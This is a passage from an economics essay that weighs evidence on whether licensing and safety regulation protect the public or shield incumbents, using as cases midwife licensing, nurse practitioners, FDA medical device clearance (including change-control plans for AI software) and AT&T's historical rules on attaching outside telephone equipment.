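Anderson and colleagues checked whether a general improvement in hygiene, rather than the licensing laws, could explain the fall in mothers' deaths. Better hygiene should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unconnected with childbirth, but these did not change when a licensing law came in. Mothers' deaths had not begun to fall before the laws. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid mothers' deaths under other causes, such as peritonitis, but deaths from those causes did not rise. As one would expect if the laws were responsible, the fall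 was greatest in towns, where officials enforced them more strictly, and in states with large black populations, whose mothers relied more on midwives.

The main cause of maternal death was childbed fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands and clothes. A midwife's licence was often very easy to get. Mississippi required no exam or diploma, and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Elsewhere a midwife could qualify through basic instruction from a public health nurse. But California, Washington and Wisconsin required both a diploma from a midwifery school and an exam.

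| What the law required | States in the comparison | Estimated fall in mothers' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 8 | about 5% |
| An exam | 5 | about 5% |
| Graduation from a midwifery school | 5 | about 13% |

The larger estimate for graduation is imprecise, and Anderson and colleagues could not rule out that all three kinds of law worked equally well. The estimate for basic instruction is more precise, and that requirement cost applicants very little.

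The midwife licensing laws would have looked like regulatory capture to anyone who judged them by their supporters. Doctors led the campaign and blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies at the time found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Many midwives were black or foreign-born women with little political influence. Several states also barred licensed midwives from using forceps or giving drugs, which reserved that work for doctors. But doctors overused forceps and injured mothers with them, so the ban that protected doctors' business probably protected mothers too.

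Anderson and colleagues had no data on what midwives charged, so they can't say what the improvement cost. They also can't fully separate the effect of training midwives from the effect of driving out bad ones. There is some evidence for training in the census, where the number of women who called themselves midwives did not fall and may have risen a little. Kleiner and Soltas found the opposite for the average licence. However, the census missed most of the neighbours and relatives who helped at births informally. The evidence on babies' deaths is weaker, and public health campaigns at the time may explain part of the result.

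### Who did not have to qualify

Some of the midwifery laws exempted, or grandfathered, women who had already practised for a set number of years. This fits poorly with the case for the laws, because an experienced midwife may still not wash her hands.

The exemption had a respectable purpose too. Midwives attended two births in five, so a state that banned all untrained midwives at once would have left many mothers without a birth attendant. Utah's exemption was narrower. It let unlicensed people attend births in emergencies and in communities without a licensed practitioner. The community exemption ends when a licensed midwife moves to town, whereas an exemption based on years of practice lasts until the holder retires.

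Grandfathering also delays a rule's benefits. Suppose a state has 100 midwives, exempts 60 of them, and halves the risk to the mothers whom the other 40 attend. Deaths fall by a fifth at first, and by half once all the exempt midwives have retired. Anderson and colleagues found that the effect grew from about 6–7% one or two years after a law to roughly 8–11% after five years or more. Retirement may explain some of that growth, though slow enforcement would produce the same pattern.

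Kleiner and Soltas's estimates fit Rottenberg's account of why incumbents ask to be exempt from new licensing requirements. Workers as a group lose from a licence, but exempt workers gain, so the whole loss falls on people who have not yet entered the occupation.

An exemption can also show whether the new requirement was necessary. If exempt and newly qualified workers practise side by side for years and their clients fare equally well, the public didn't need the requirement. Barrios's comparison comes close to this test, since accountants with and without the extra 30 hours worked in the same profession.

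### Letting in a new kind of provider

A new kind of provider usually wants to do work that the law already reserves for somebody else. Nurse practitioners, a profession dating only from the 1960s, are nurses with advanced training who diagnose and treat patients. American states had to decide which of the doctors' tasks to add to their scope of practice and whether a doctor must supervise them. States made different choices, so researchers can compare the results.

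Morris Kleiner, the co-author of the study of contested licences, examined one such limit with other colleagues in 2016. According to a summary by Anderson and colleagues, routine check-ups for children cost more in states that barred nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs, and infant mortality was no different. Infant deaths are a blunt measure here, because very few can depend on who may prescribe a controlled drug. The finding makes a disaster unlikely, but smaller harms could go undetected.

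Research on nurse-midwives, who are registered nurses with midwifery training, measured quality more directly. A 2017 study that Anderson and colleagues describe found that requiring a doctor to supervise nurse-midwives made no difference to birth weight, length of pregnancy or injuries at birth, but made caesarean sections more likely. Other studies in Farronato and colleagues' review found that patients got care more easily where nurses had more independence. Easier access is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that the care was as good.

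The main contrary evidence comes from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, where the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen compared nurse practitioners with doctors. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and their patients did worse. Emergency care is a more demanding test than a routine check-up because patients may have almost anything wrong with them.

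The two sets of results may both be right, because they compare nurse practitioners with different alternatives. The patients Chan and Chen studied would otherwise have seen a doctor in the same building, while a family in a town with no doctor may have to choose between a nurse practitioner and a long wait. A limit on scope of practice can therefore protect patients in a well-staffed hospital and harm them in a place with no doctor, which is an argument for varying the limits by task and place of care.

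Licensing restricts entry to work that anyone could do before, but it can open a market where the law had barred practitioners or left their status unclear. Some states, for example, have created a licence for midwives who are not nurses, which gives mothers another lawful choice. In a study of births from 1989 to 2021, the economist Kiser found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states did this, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

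### What the successful rules had in common

The midwifery laws dealt with a serious harm that mothers could not detect. An infection carried on a midwife's hands could kill a mother before she could warn her neighbours. Stricter licensing adds little for trades like house painting, where bad work is visible and not deadly, so reviews and word of mouth work well.

The laws' requirements were also directly related to what was killing people. Midwives learned to keep clean, to interfere as little as possible and to send for a doctor at the first signs of trouble. In some states an inspector could check a midwife's equipment. The 150-hour rule, by contrast, counts hours of study, which a candidate can complete without getting any better at the work clients depend on.

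The starting standard was also low, which mattered because the alternative to a licensed midwife was often an untrained neighbour. A standard that few midwives could meet would have sent more mothers to untrained neighbours. Leland's theory implies the same danger when standards are set too high.

One strong study from the era before antibiotics is limited evidence for a general rule. Nobody has tested these conditions one at a time, and the laws also started from nothing, when the first simple precautions do the most good. Still, the conditions are more believable because they fit together. When a rule targets a particular harm, the harm indicates how much training is enough. A rule aimed at dirty hands, for example, needs only a short course on keeping them clean. Without a particular harm to set that limit, requirements like those for Illinois barbers can keep growing for decades.

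## Does medical device clearance keep out bad products or new firms?

Researchers can study this question more closely for medical devices than for most occupations, because American and European regulators have required different amounts of proof for the same products. American states set their own rules for devices until 1976, when Congress gave the job to the FDA after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured several thousand women. Extra testing seems to have been worthwhile for heart stents, whose quality was hard to predict. For older kinds of device, strict review kept out new firms and seems to have done little for safety.

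### Three routes into the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, generally only have to register. Class II includes infusion pumps, and Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could seriously harm them, such as pacemakers.

Most Class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) process. The maker picks a device already lawfully on sale, called the predicate, and argues that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same purpose, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions of safety. Laboratory tests, sometimes with a small study of patients, are usually enough to show equivalence. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale.

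A device with no predicate falls into Class III automatically, however mild its risks. Since 1997, its maker has been able to ask the FDA to put it in Class I or II through the De Novo process. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate, so competitors can use the cheaper 510(k) process for similar devices.

Class III devices normally need pre-market approval. The maker has to show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective, which usually means clinical trials. It agrees on a plan with the FDA, runs the trials, applies, and then typically answers at least two rounds of questions. The next firm with the same kind of device also has to produce its own evidence.

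| Route | What the maker must show | Standard fee | Small-business fee | FDA's goal for its review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| De Novo | That the risks are low enough for Class I or II | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Pre-market approval | Safety and effectiveness | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days |

The fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. The review-time goals come from an unofficial guide, rapath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*. Firms wait longer than these goals suggest because the FDA doesn't count the time a firm takes to answer its questions. Between 1977 and 2007, Class III devices took an average of 18 months to win approval.

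The FDA discounts its fees for firms with sales of up to $100 million, and waives the fee on a first pre-market application from a firm with sales of up to $30 million. But fees are a small part of the cost. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young firms that put the average cost of meeting the FDA's demands at $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for pre-market approval. The firms had some reason to overstate the burden, but even if approval cost a third of their figure, the small-business discount of about $480,000 would cover only about 2% of it.

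Small businesses filed 51% of the 4,151 applications for 510(k) clearance and 81% of the 69 De Novo requests in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Those figures leave out firms that gave up before applying.

MedTech Dive reports that a draft agreement on FDA fees for 2028 to 2032 would limit small-business waivers to American firms and raise registration fees for overseas ones. Inspecting overseas factories may cost the FDA more, which could justify the higher registration fees. Limiting the waivers to American firms seems harder to justify on safety grounds.

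### Private checkers in Europe

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies check devices. National governments appoint and audit them, and there were more than 70 when *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) described the system. A manufacturer can go to any notified body that covers its type of product. If the device passes, it carries the CE mark and the manufacturer can sell it in every member country.

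A firm that chooses its own checker has a reason to look for a lenient one, and a checker that refuses too often may lose customers. But an entrant that makes no progress with one notified body can try another, so a single slow office can't block it.

For Class III devices, the European rules of 1993 required the maker to show that the device was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof that the device worked well for patients, often from a large randomized trial. European governments had just been through a long struggle to harmonize their food and drug rules and wanted to avoid another detailed approval process.

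The European Union has since tightened its rules. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, a study of Czech firms, puts the cost of an assessment under the old rules at 150,000 to 600,000 Czech crowns, or very roughly $7,000 to $26,000. It concludes that the new rules should make devices safer, but that their requirements for clinical data may push some small firms out of the business.

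### What extra testing bought

Grennan and Town used the gap between the two systems to estimate how much testing is worth. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Their data covered monthly prices and use from 2004 to 2013 at 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

European doctors had far more choice, with 39 stents on sale in an average month compared with 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier on average, or 17 months earlier for the more advanced kind that releases a drug. But American doctors had more evidence about the stents they implanted. Makers had published a trial before launch for 86% of the stents sold in the United States and 20% of those sold in Europe. The typical trial evidence covered 1,313 patients for an American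 launch and 280 for a European one.

Grennan and Town compared stents within Europe, because simply comparing the two markets would mix up the effect of testing with other differences between them. Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran the larger trials that the FDA wanted, and European cardiologists learned the results through journals and conferences. Other stents sold there had no such trials, although doctors were about equally unsure of both groups at launch.

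Use of the stents that were in American trials rose about 2.7-fold over their first two years, relative to the number of patients who got no stent. Use of the other stents rose about 1.5-fold. Variation in use fell by more than half among the stents in trials, as we would expect if doctors were replacing guesses with knowledge, and much less among the others.

The difference between the two groups is not quite statistically significant, so the case also depends on other evidence. Grennan and Town ran the same analysis on the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which face similar requirements in the two systems, and found no sign of learning. They also describe a stent called CoStar, which looked promising in small studies. Its European sales collapsed after a large American trial showed that it worked less well than existing stents.

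#### How long should a trial be?

To find the best length for a trial, Grennan and Town built a model of doctors, manufacturers and a regulator. Doctors in the model value a stent at its expected quality minus a penalty for uncertainty, which is proportional to the variance of their beliefs about its quality. After European testing and a further *T* months of an American-style trial, that variance is

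σ²(T) = 1 / (1/σ<sub>Q</sub>² + 1/σ<sub>EU</sub>² + T/σ<sub>A</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>Q</sub> measures how much new stents vary in quality (estimated at 0.31), 1/σ<sub>EU</sub>² is the information from European testing (18.8), and 1/σ<sub>A</sub>² is the information from each month of the larger trial (1.6). For doctors who knew nothing about a particular new stent, the standard deviation of its quality would therefore be 0.31. European testing cuts that to 0.19, an extra year of trials to 0.14, and a second extra year to 0.12. The first extra year removes about twice as much uncertainty as the second.

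Each extra month of testing keeps a stent from patients for a month and costs its maker about $1.6 million, which some firms will not expect to earn back, so they will stay out. Grennan and Town calculated that the best length of testing was 17 months beyond what Europe required if cost deterred no firms, and 16 months if firms entered only when they expected to profit. The American delay was 10 months for all stents and 17 for those that release a drug, so American policy was close to the best available.

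Testing devices for the best length of time would have raised the total gain to European patients and firms by 4% to 6%. That increase fell to between 1% and 3% once Grennan and Town accounted for what Europe was already learning from American trials without paying for them, and the lower figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Europe's lenient rules did little harm partly because American rules were strict; if the United States had cut its requirements to the European level, Europe would have lost 6.4%.

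The rule also protected incumbents. With 12 extra months of trials, the model predicts 76 new stents over ten years if the cost deters nobody and 32 if it deters every firm that doesn't expect a profit. Firms already selling stents in January 2004 gain because their competitors enter the market later or not at all. Patients still benefit overall, partly because the first stents to drop out are worse on average than the rest.

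The main weakness of the demand test, that buyers often can't judge quality, matters little here because the buyers were heart specialists who follow trial results closely. But the estimates cover only the additional proof of effectiveness, because both systems already required basic safety tests. They also leave out inventors who never started work on a stent because of the cost of approval.

Grennan and Town warn against applying their result to other products. Extra testing would have been worth almost nothing if new stents had varied half as much in quality, or if doctors had learned a fifth as much from each month of a trial. The total gain could also have vanished if trials had cost five times as much.

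They found that doctors learned essentially nothing from the ordinary use of stents, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. Post-market surveillance would collect that information. If it taught doctors as much as a trial and cost nothing, Europe would need no extra trials before sale, and the total gain would be 15% to 18% larger than without surveillance. Real surveillance would do worse, since it costs money and doctors don't assign stents at random.

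### Why the first firm waits longest

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first device of its kind took 7.2 months (34%) longer to win pre-market approval than the next. But for drugs, later entrants wait longer. The device study covered 847 devices, and her thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), gives the details.

The first device on the market can expect to be the only one for about 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices. The extra delay equals about a fifth of that time, and Stern estimates that it costs the firm at least 7% of the device's development cost.

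Stern studied heart devices using product codes, by which the FDA groups similar devices. The first device in a new code took five to seven months longer to review, even when the FDA already knew the technology. For example, the FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator in 1984, and from 1997 it gave some redesigned models a new code. Being the first to use a technology added no further delay, so reviewers' unfamiliarity with new technology doesn't seem to explain the longer reviews.

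The lack of written criteria seems to have slowed reviews. The FDA published its criteria for drug-releasing stents in 2008, after approving four of them. Stern estimates that, across the groups of heart devices for which the FDA published such guidance, later reviews were about six months (roughly 40%) shorter. Only 15 of the applications in her comparison came after the guidance, and the FDA may have written it for categories where reviews were about to speed up anyway. She tried to allow for this by matching the devices with similar ones that had no guidance.

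If she is right, pioneers are delayed partly because they have to find out what the FDA wants, and the firms that follow can use what they learned. The FDA could shorten that part of the delay without lowering its standard. It probably can't publish full criteria before it has seen any applications, but it could have done so well before the fifth stent.

Small firms are the least able to afford the delay. Depending on the definition, small independent firms made up 7% to 17% of first entrants in Stern's heart-device data and 14% to 23% of later ones, though the samples are small and the differences are at best weakly significant. Acorn Cardiovascular is an extreme case. In 2002 it believed it was close to approval for a device to shrink enlarged hearts, but the FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

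Stern's thesis also reports that, among the outside experts who advise the FDA on new products, those with financial ties to industry were 18% more likely than their colleagues to vote for a new device. The extra votes went to devices made by competitors of the firms that paid them. A simple theory of capture would predict votes against competitors. But a firm may gain when a competitor goes first if the first device has the slowest review. Stern found some support for this explanation and describes it as preliminary.

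### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. Rogers studied 12 types that it moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and dozens more that it moved from Class II to Class I. He compared each with similar devices whose class did not change.

| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | At least 140% more | 62% more, but not significant in his preferred comparison |
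| New firms | 600% more | 72% more |
| Prices of procedures that use the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Reports of serious harm | No consistent change | Hospitalizations 61–71% lower |

The 600% increase started from a low base, rising from about one new firm per device type every ten years to about seven. After a move from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least experience of FDA review submitted about 850% more devices, compared with 50% more for the most experienced. That fits Carpenter's model, in which a cautious regulator favours the firms it knows. Most of the newcomers were also independent. Rogers looked up 20 new makers of spinal implants, and only one was a subsidiary of another company.

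Injuries fell when the FDA reduced its review, and Rogers's explanation is that review had protected manufacturers from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that pre-market approval blocks many injury claims under state law, and in the 1990s many 510(k) devices had substantial protection too. Makers of Class I devices had none, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large firms, which have assets to lose in court. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost their legal protection, and safety did not change.

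Approval can protect an incumbent from lawsuits by injured customers as well as from competitors. Rogers suggests making small firms carry liability insurance, because a firm that would go bankrupt rather than pay damages has less to fear from a lawsuit.

The safety results warrant some caution. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* described the effects of moving devices from Class III to Class II, as reported in an earlier version of that paper, as mixed and somewhat noisy. The current version still shows a possible rise in hospitalizations after those moves. The FDA also chose devices it already thought fairly safe, so the results are weak evidence about other devices. The price estimate is based on only 15 types of device, and it falls from 32% to about 14% when human experts, rather than a language model, match devices to procedures.

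Rogers also found that moving a device to a lower class had better safety effects for older types of device. On his fitted lines, moving a device from Class III to II stops adding to the risk once the type is about 30 years old, and moving it from Class II to I does so at about 63 years. These thresholds are rough, but they help to reconcile his results with those of Grennan and Town. A trial is most useful when a product's quality is uncertain. In Grennan and Town's model, the best extra trial shrinks to almost nothing as that uncertainty falls, and engineers had already discovered the faults of most of the devices Rogers studied.

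Yet a device can stay in its regulatory class after the uncertainty that justified that class is gone. The FDA took nearly ten years to move daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II, largely because the data it relied on, which would let other firms in, belonged to manufacturers already in the market.

### How a flaw passes from one device to the next

There is also evidence that the FDA lets through too much. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites a 2011 study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which a device could cause serious harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) process. Thirteen of those 80 were Class III devices, which should normally go through pre-market approval.

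The 71% figure is a poor measure of the 510(k) process, because almost every device goes through it. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared roughly 12,100 devices that way and granted about 170 new pre-market approvals. An approved device is more likely to be recalled than a cleared one. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covered 2008 to 2017, found that 5.8% of approved devices and 0.9% of cleared ones could be expected to have the most serious kind of recall within nine years. This doesn't show that approval is useless, because approved devices tend to be riskier to begin with. A faulty pacemaker, for example, is far more dangerous than a faulty thermometer.

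Comparing 510(k) devices with one another is fairer. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a recall of the most serious kind between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 had relied on a predicate that itself had such a recall, which the law allows. A device based on a recalled predicate was 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as a matched device with a different predicate. If the usual risk is about 0.9% over nine years, that would mean a risk of nearly 6%.

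MedTech Dive describes a second study in which devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled. Devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, which fits Rogers's finding about age.

The FDA told The Hill that it acts to keep a device off the market if it relies on a recalled predicate and its maker has not fixed the cause of the recall. This is reasonable because a new device may copy everything about its predicate except the faulty part. Banning recalled predicates would also miss most cases. According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program*, only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. For the rest, somebody would have to check every later device that relied on them.

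Small differences can also add up over a chain of predicates. Suppose each new version of an implant is 5% larger than its predicate, and the FDA reasonably considers a 5% difference unimportant. The tenth version after the original is 63% larger than the original, although nobody compared the two. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* links this process to metal-on-metal hip implants and surgical meshes, both well-known failures.

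Predicates also help new firms, because an entrant can rely on the evidence behind an established competitor's product without the competitor's permission. Without predicates, thousands of firms would have to run trials to prove again what is already known about products such as infusion pumps. But a firm gets this help only if its product resembles one already on sale. A firm with a new kind of device pays a De Novo fee nearly seven times the 510(k) fee, and its competitors can then use its device as their predicate.

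Requiring trials for all 510(k) devices would be an expensive way to deal with inherited flaws. It would be cheaper to trace, after each serious recall, the later devices that were cleared based on the recalled one, and require their manufacturers to show that they don't share the fault. That burden would fall on incumbents and entrants alike, and only where there was a known danger.

### Software that changes after clearance

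The FDA's review routes suit a product that stays the same after it goes on sale, but software makers often revise theirs. Under the ordinary rules, the maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining an AI model that reads X-rays might require one, but fixing a typo on a screen wouldn't.

A firm that made such a change every month would pay about $344,000 a year in standard 510(k) fees, or $86,000 as a small business. Even the fastest type of 510(k) review has a 30-day goal, so the firm would always have an application pending. It could avoid this by updating less often, but then patients would keep using a version the firm knew how to improve.

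Congress created a way around the problem in December 2022, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its future changes in its original application and, if the FDA accepts the plan, can carry them out without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

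Suppose a firm sells a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, and it wants to retrain the program every three months. Its plan might specify which new images it will train on, which separate images it will test on, and how many cases each version must catch. A version that fails the test stays off the market. If the firm also wants the program to look for tumours, it needs a new application because that is a new purpose.

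A plan replaces many small reviews with one larger one, which should help a small firm, though less so if the firm can't predict how its product will change or has too little data to test the changes. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of European software rules, found that a lack of knowledge of the rules can also keep start-ups out of the market.

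Plans also work only if firms follow them, because the FDA doesn't review each update before it reaches patients. Grennan and Town found that doctors learned nothing from the ordinary use of stents, so ordinary use may not reveal a bad software update either. A program can perform well on the firm's test images and worse at a hospital with older scanners, and nobody will know unless somebody collects the results.

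The 2022 law guards against drift from one firm's product to the next by letting a later applicant use as its predicate only the version that the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan. An entrant therefore doesn't have to match the improvements an incumbent has made since, but the FDA may clear a new program that is as good as the incumbent's was three years ago and worse than the one hospitals use now.

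## What happened when the telephone company stopped deciding which equipment was safe?

The FDA doesn't sell medical devices, so it earns nothing by keeping one off the market. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), however, had a financial stake in the equipment it judged. It ran local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones, supplied the telephones, and decided what else customers could connect. In 1977 an open standard replaced AT&T's judgment, and AT&T's own new models had to meet it.

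The change was close to an experiment in who should run a safety check, because the feared harm stayed the same throughout. Badly made equipment could injure telephone workers or spoil other people's calls. The experiment was imperfect because the change happened across the whole country at once and electronics were improving anyway.

| Period | What a competitor's equipment needed | What AT&T's own equipment needed |
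|---|---|---|
| Until 1968 | AT&T's permission | No outside approval |
| 1969 to 1977 | A protective device supplied by AT&T | No outside approval and no device |
| From 1977 | Registration with the regulator, or a protective device | The same, except for most existing equipment |
| From 2001 | A private certifier's approval, or the maker's own declaration | The same |

### A cup on the mouthpiece

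After Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired, AT&T kept control of telephone sets by cutting off customers who attached anyone else's, according to the Second Circuit's *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), an appeals court ruling in a competitor's lawsuit. The ban appeared in AT&T's tariffs, the prices and conditions that a telephone company files with its regulators. State regulators and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over interstate telephone regulation in 1934, had a reason to accept the ban, because a telephone sends electrical signals into a network that everyone shares.

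The ban also covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Tran's *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* puts the number in use in 1950 at about 40,000, or one for every 900 Bell telephones. The cup's maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, and seven years later the FCC sided with AT&T. It found that the cup did no physical damage to the network but could muffle the speaker's voice, which it counted as a harm to the public.

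In *Hush-a-Phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit overturned the Federal Communications Commission's decision to let AT&T ban the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that fit over the mouthpiece and muffled the speaker's voice. Customers could already do the same with a cupped hand, and either way only the two people on the call were affected. The court held that AT&T couldn't forbid a use that was "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

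In a footnote, the D.C. Circuit also objected to the procedure. AT&T could sell a new device until the FCC told it to stop, but a competitor had to wait for the FCC's approval. Any delay therefore helped AT&T, and the FCC had taken four years to decide this case after hearing the final arguments.

AT&T then changed its tariff as little as it could. According to a description Tran quotes, the new tariff still banned all equipment that connected electrically to the line and required makers of any other equipment to prove it was harmless.

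### The Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, designed the Carterfone for people without a telephone in reach, such as oilfield workers. An operator laid an ordinary handset in a cradle connected to a two-way radio, and the caller could then talk to someone in the field. The cradle had no electrical connection to the telephone line. Carter's company sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers that they could lose their service for using one.

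AT&T argued that it was responsible for the whole system and so had to control every part of it. It also argued that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. AT&T could improve the network and revise its standards whenever it liked, and customers whose equipment no longer met the standards would have to rebuild it or stop using it.

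The FCC's hearing examiner found one trivial incident in all the Carterfone's years of use, but he still thought a general ban was sensible because some other device might do serious damage. The FCC disagreed. It ruled that the ban had been unlawful and struck it down for the future, because it kept out harmless and harmful devices alike. The FCC also rejected AT&T's defence that it hadn't known the Carterfone was harmless, since AT&T would have banned the device anyway.

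The FCC left AT&T free to propose technical standards that would keep out dangerous equipment. When AT&T asked it to reconsider, the FCC replied that enforcing standards would be no harder than enforcing a total ban. Carter, who had also sued for $1.35 million, settled for a reported $375,000 and left his company a little over a year later, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968*.

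### AT&T's protective device

AT&T's January 1969 tariff let customers connect competitors' equipment, but only through a "protective connecting arrangement" that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. AT&T did not propose standards for the equipment.

AT&T told the Second Circuit that its planners had thought standards were feasible but feared antitrust trouble if AT&T wrote and enforced them itself. The planners also thought that good equipment, badly installed, was as dangerous as bad equipment. Both reasons have some merit, since a company that sets the test for its competitors risks a lawsuit, and approving a design doesn't guarantee that each unit will be wired properly.

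History of Computer Communications' *Computer Inquiry I and the Carterfone* describes the version for modems, which let computers communicate over telephone lines. It was a circuit board that came with a separate telephone. The board limited the power of the modem's signal so it couldn't overload the network, and left dialling and other control signals to AT&T's equipment. At first, customers therefore had to make every connection by hand, although AT&T's own modems could dial and answer unattended. An automated version followed in mid-1970.

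In August 1968 AT&T proposed to charge $10 for installation and $2 a month, and the monthly rent ended up at $2 to $4. Over five years, these charges would add $130 to $250 to the cost of a competitor's modem and nothing to the cost of AT&T's. The lost functions may well have mattered more, because unattended operation is a major reason to connect two computers.

By January 1972 more than 10,000 protective devices for modems were in use, and by 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of protective device for different equipment, according to *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*, a chapter of History of Computer Communications. The chapter gives a total of 160,000 devices of all kinds in use in July 1978, but another chapter has a garbled figure that could mean 1.16 million.

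The telephone companies maintained that they charged no more for the devices than they cost to provide. Even if that was true, the devices could still protect AT&T by raising its rivals' costs, the tactic that Salop and Scheffman analysed. One judge who wanted to keep the devices conceded this effect, finding it hard to see why a customer would buy a telephone and then pay rent for a device that in effect came free with AT&T's own.

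#### Why AT&T's equipment didn't need one

AT&T said that it maintained its own equipment and knew it worked, but that a customer might neglect a modem until a short circuit sent a dangerous voltage down the line.

That would justify treating customers' equipment differently, but the boundary AT&T drew was odd. According to the History of Computer Communications, telephone companies could buy modems from independent manufacturers and supply them to customers without a protective device. A customer who bought the identical modem directly from the manufacturer needed the device. AT&T also let the armed forces and television networks connect their own equipment.

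In late 1971 AT&T proposed to require the devices on leased lines, which had been exempt. Independent modem makers competed hardest on those lines. At the same time, AT&T proposed to cut the rent on its own modems. There may have been an engineering reason to extend the requirement, but the timing makes it look like a response to competition.

The FCC had let the 1969 tariff take effect without approving it, and planned informal technical conferences to work out something better. The Department of Justice asked for a formal investigation. In the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969), the majority refused, reasoning that engineers would settle technical questions better than lawyers in a hearing room. The FCC's chairman admitted that the agency had limited expertise of its own, the same weakness that had left it dependent on RCA's advice about FM radio.

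Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented. Eight months had passed without any of the promised conferences. He argued that when an agency is slow to let in a new product, the delay gives established firms time to adapt. The delay in this case lasted until 1977.

### What the engineers found

The conferences eventually led to a National Academy of Sciences study, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), which concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful, as AT&T had warned. Its panel examined the dangers of hazardous voltages, excessive signal levels, electrically unbalanced lines and faulty control signals.

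The panel also found that either AT&T's protective device or a programme of standards could prevent harm to the network. Under the programme, somebody with proper authority would certify equipment, installation and maintenance, and enforce that certification. The panel saw no technical reason why either method should hold back innovation much. It left the choice to others because that depended on economics and industrial structure.

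Both sides could cite the report. AT&T told the Second Circuit that the report had found its device appropriate on balance, but the National Academy of Sciences' letter to the FCC is more neutral and presents the two methods as options to use separately or together. Critics complained that two of the panel's members were Bell System officials. Any resulting bias would have favoured AT&T, so the panel's finding that certification would work is more convincing.

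A second study for the FCC, by the consultants Dittberner Associates, found that manufacturers could easily build protective circuits into their own products and that a certification programme would be inexpensive.

AT&T conceded that it had no "statistically meaningful" data on harm from competitors' equipment. In 1973 state regulators, who mostly supported AT&T, published a study of 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' own equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the same data and found no meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'.

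The two conclusions are less contradictory than they look. A list of 1,523 faults shows that faults happen, but showing that competitors' equipment is worse also requires knowing how many of their devices were in use and how often AT&T's own equipment failed.

Some competitors did sell faulty products. Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, and the FCC sided with the company, assuming that four batteries couldn't hurt a telephone network. But Phonemate had designed the machine wrongly, and it could do harm in some circumstances, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. The company quietly agreed to put protective circuitry from AT&T inside every machine.

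The Supreme Court of California considered complaints about another answering machine, the Phonemaster 1040. Critics said that some models used a power supply that no safety laboratory had listed, and that installers had made mistakes in two cases. They accepted that the makers could presumably correct these faults, but thought this would take a certification programme.

These two cases are the best argument against abolishing the check. They also support moving it, since both problems were fixed by improving the machine rather than by putting a separate box on the customer's wall.

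### The registration programme

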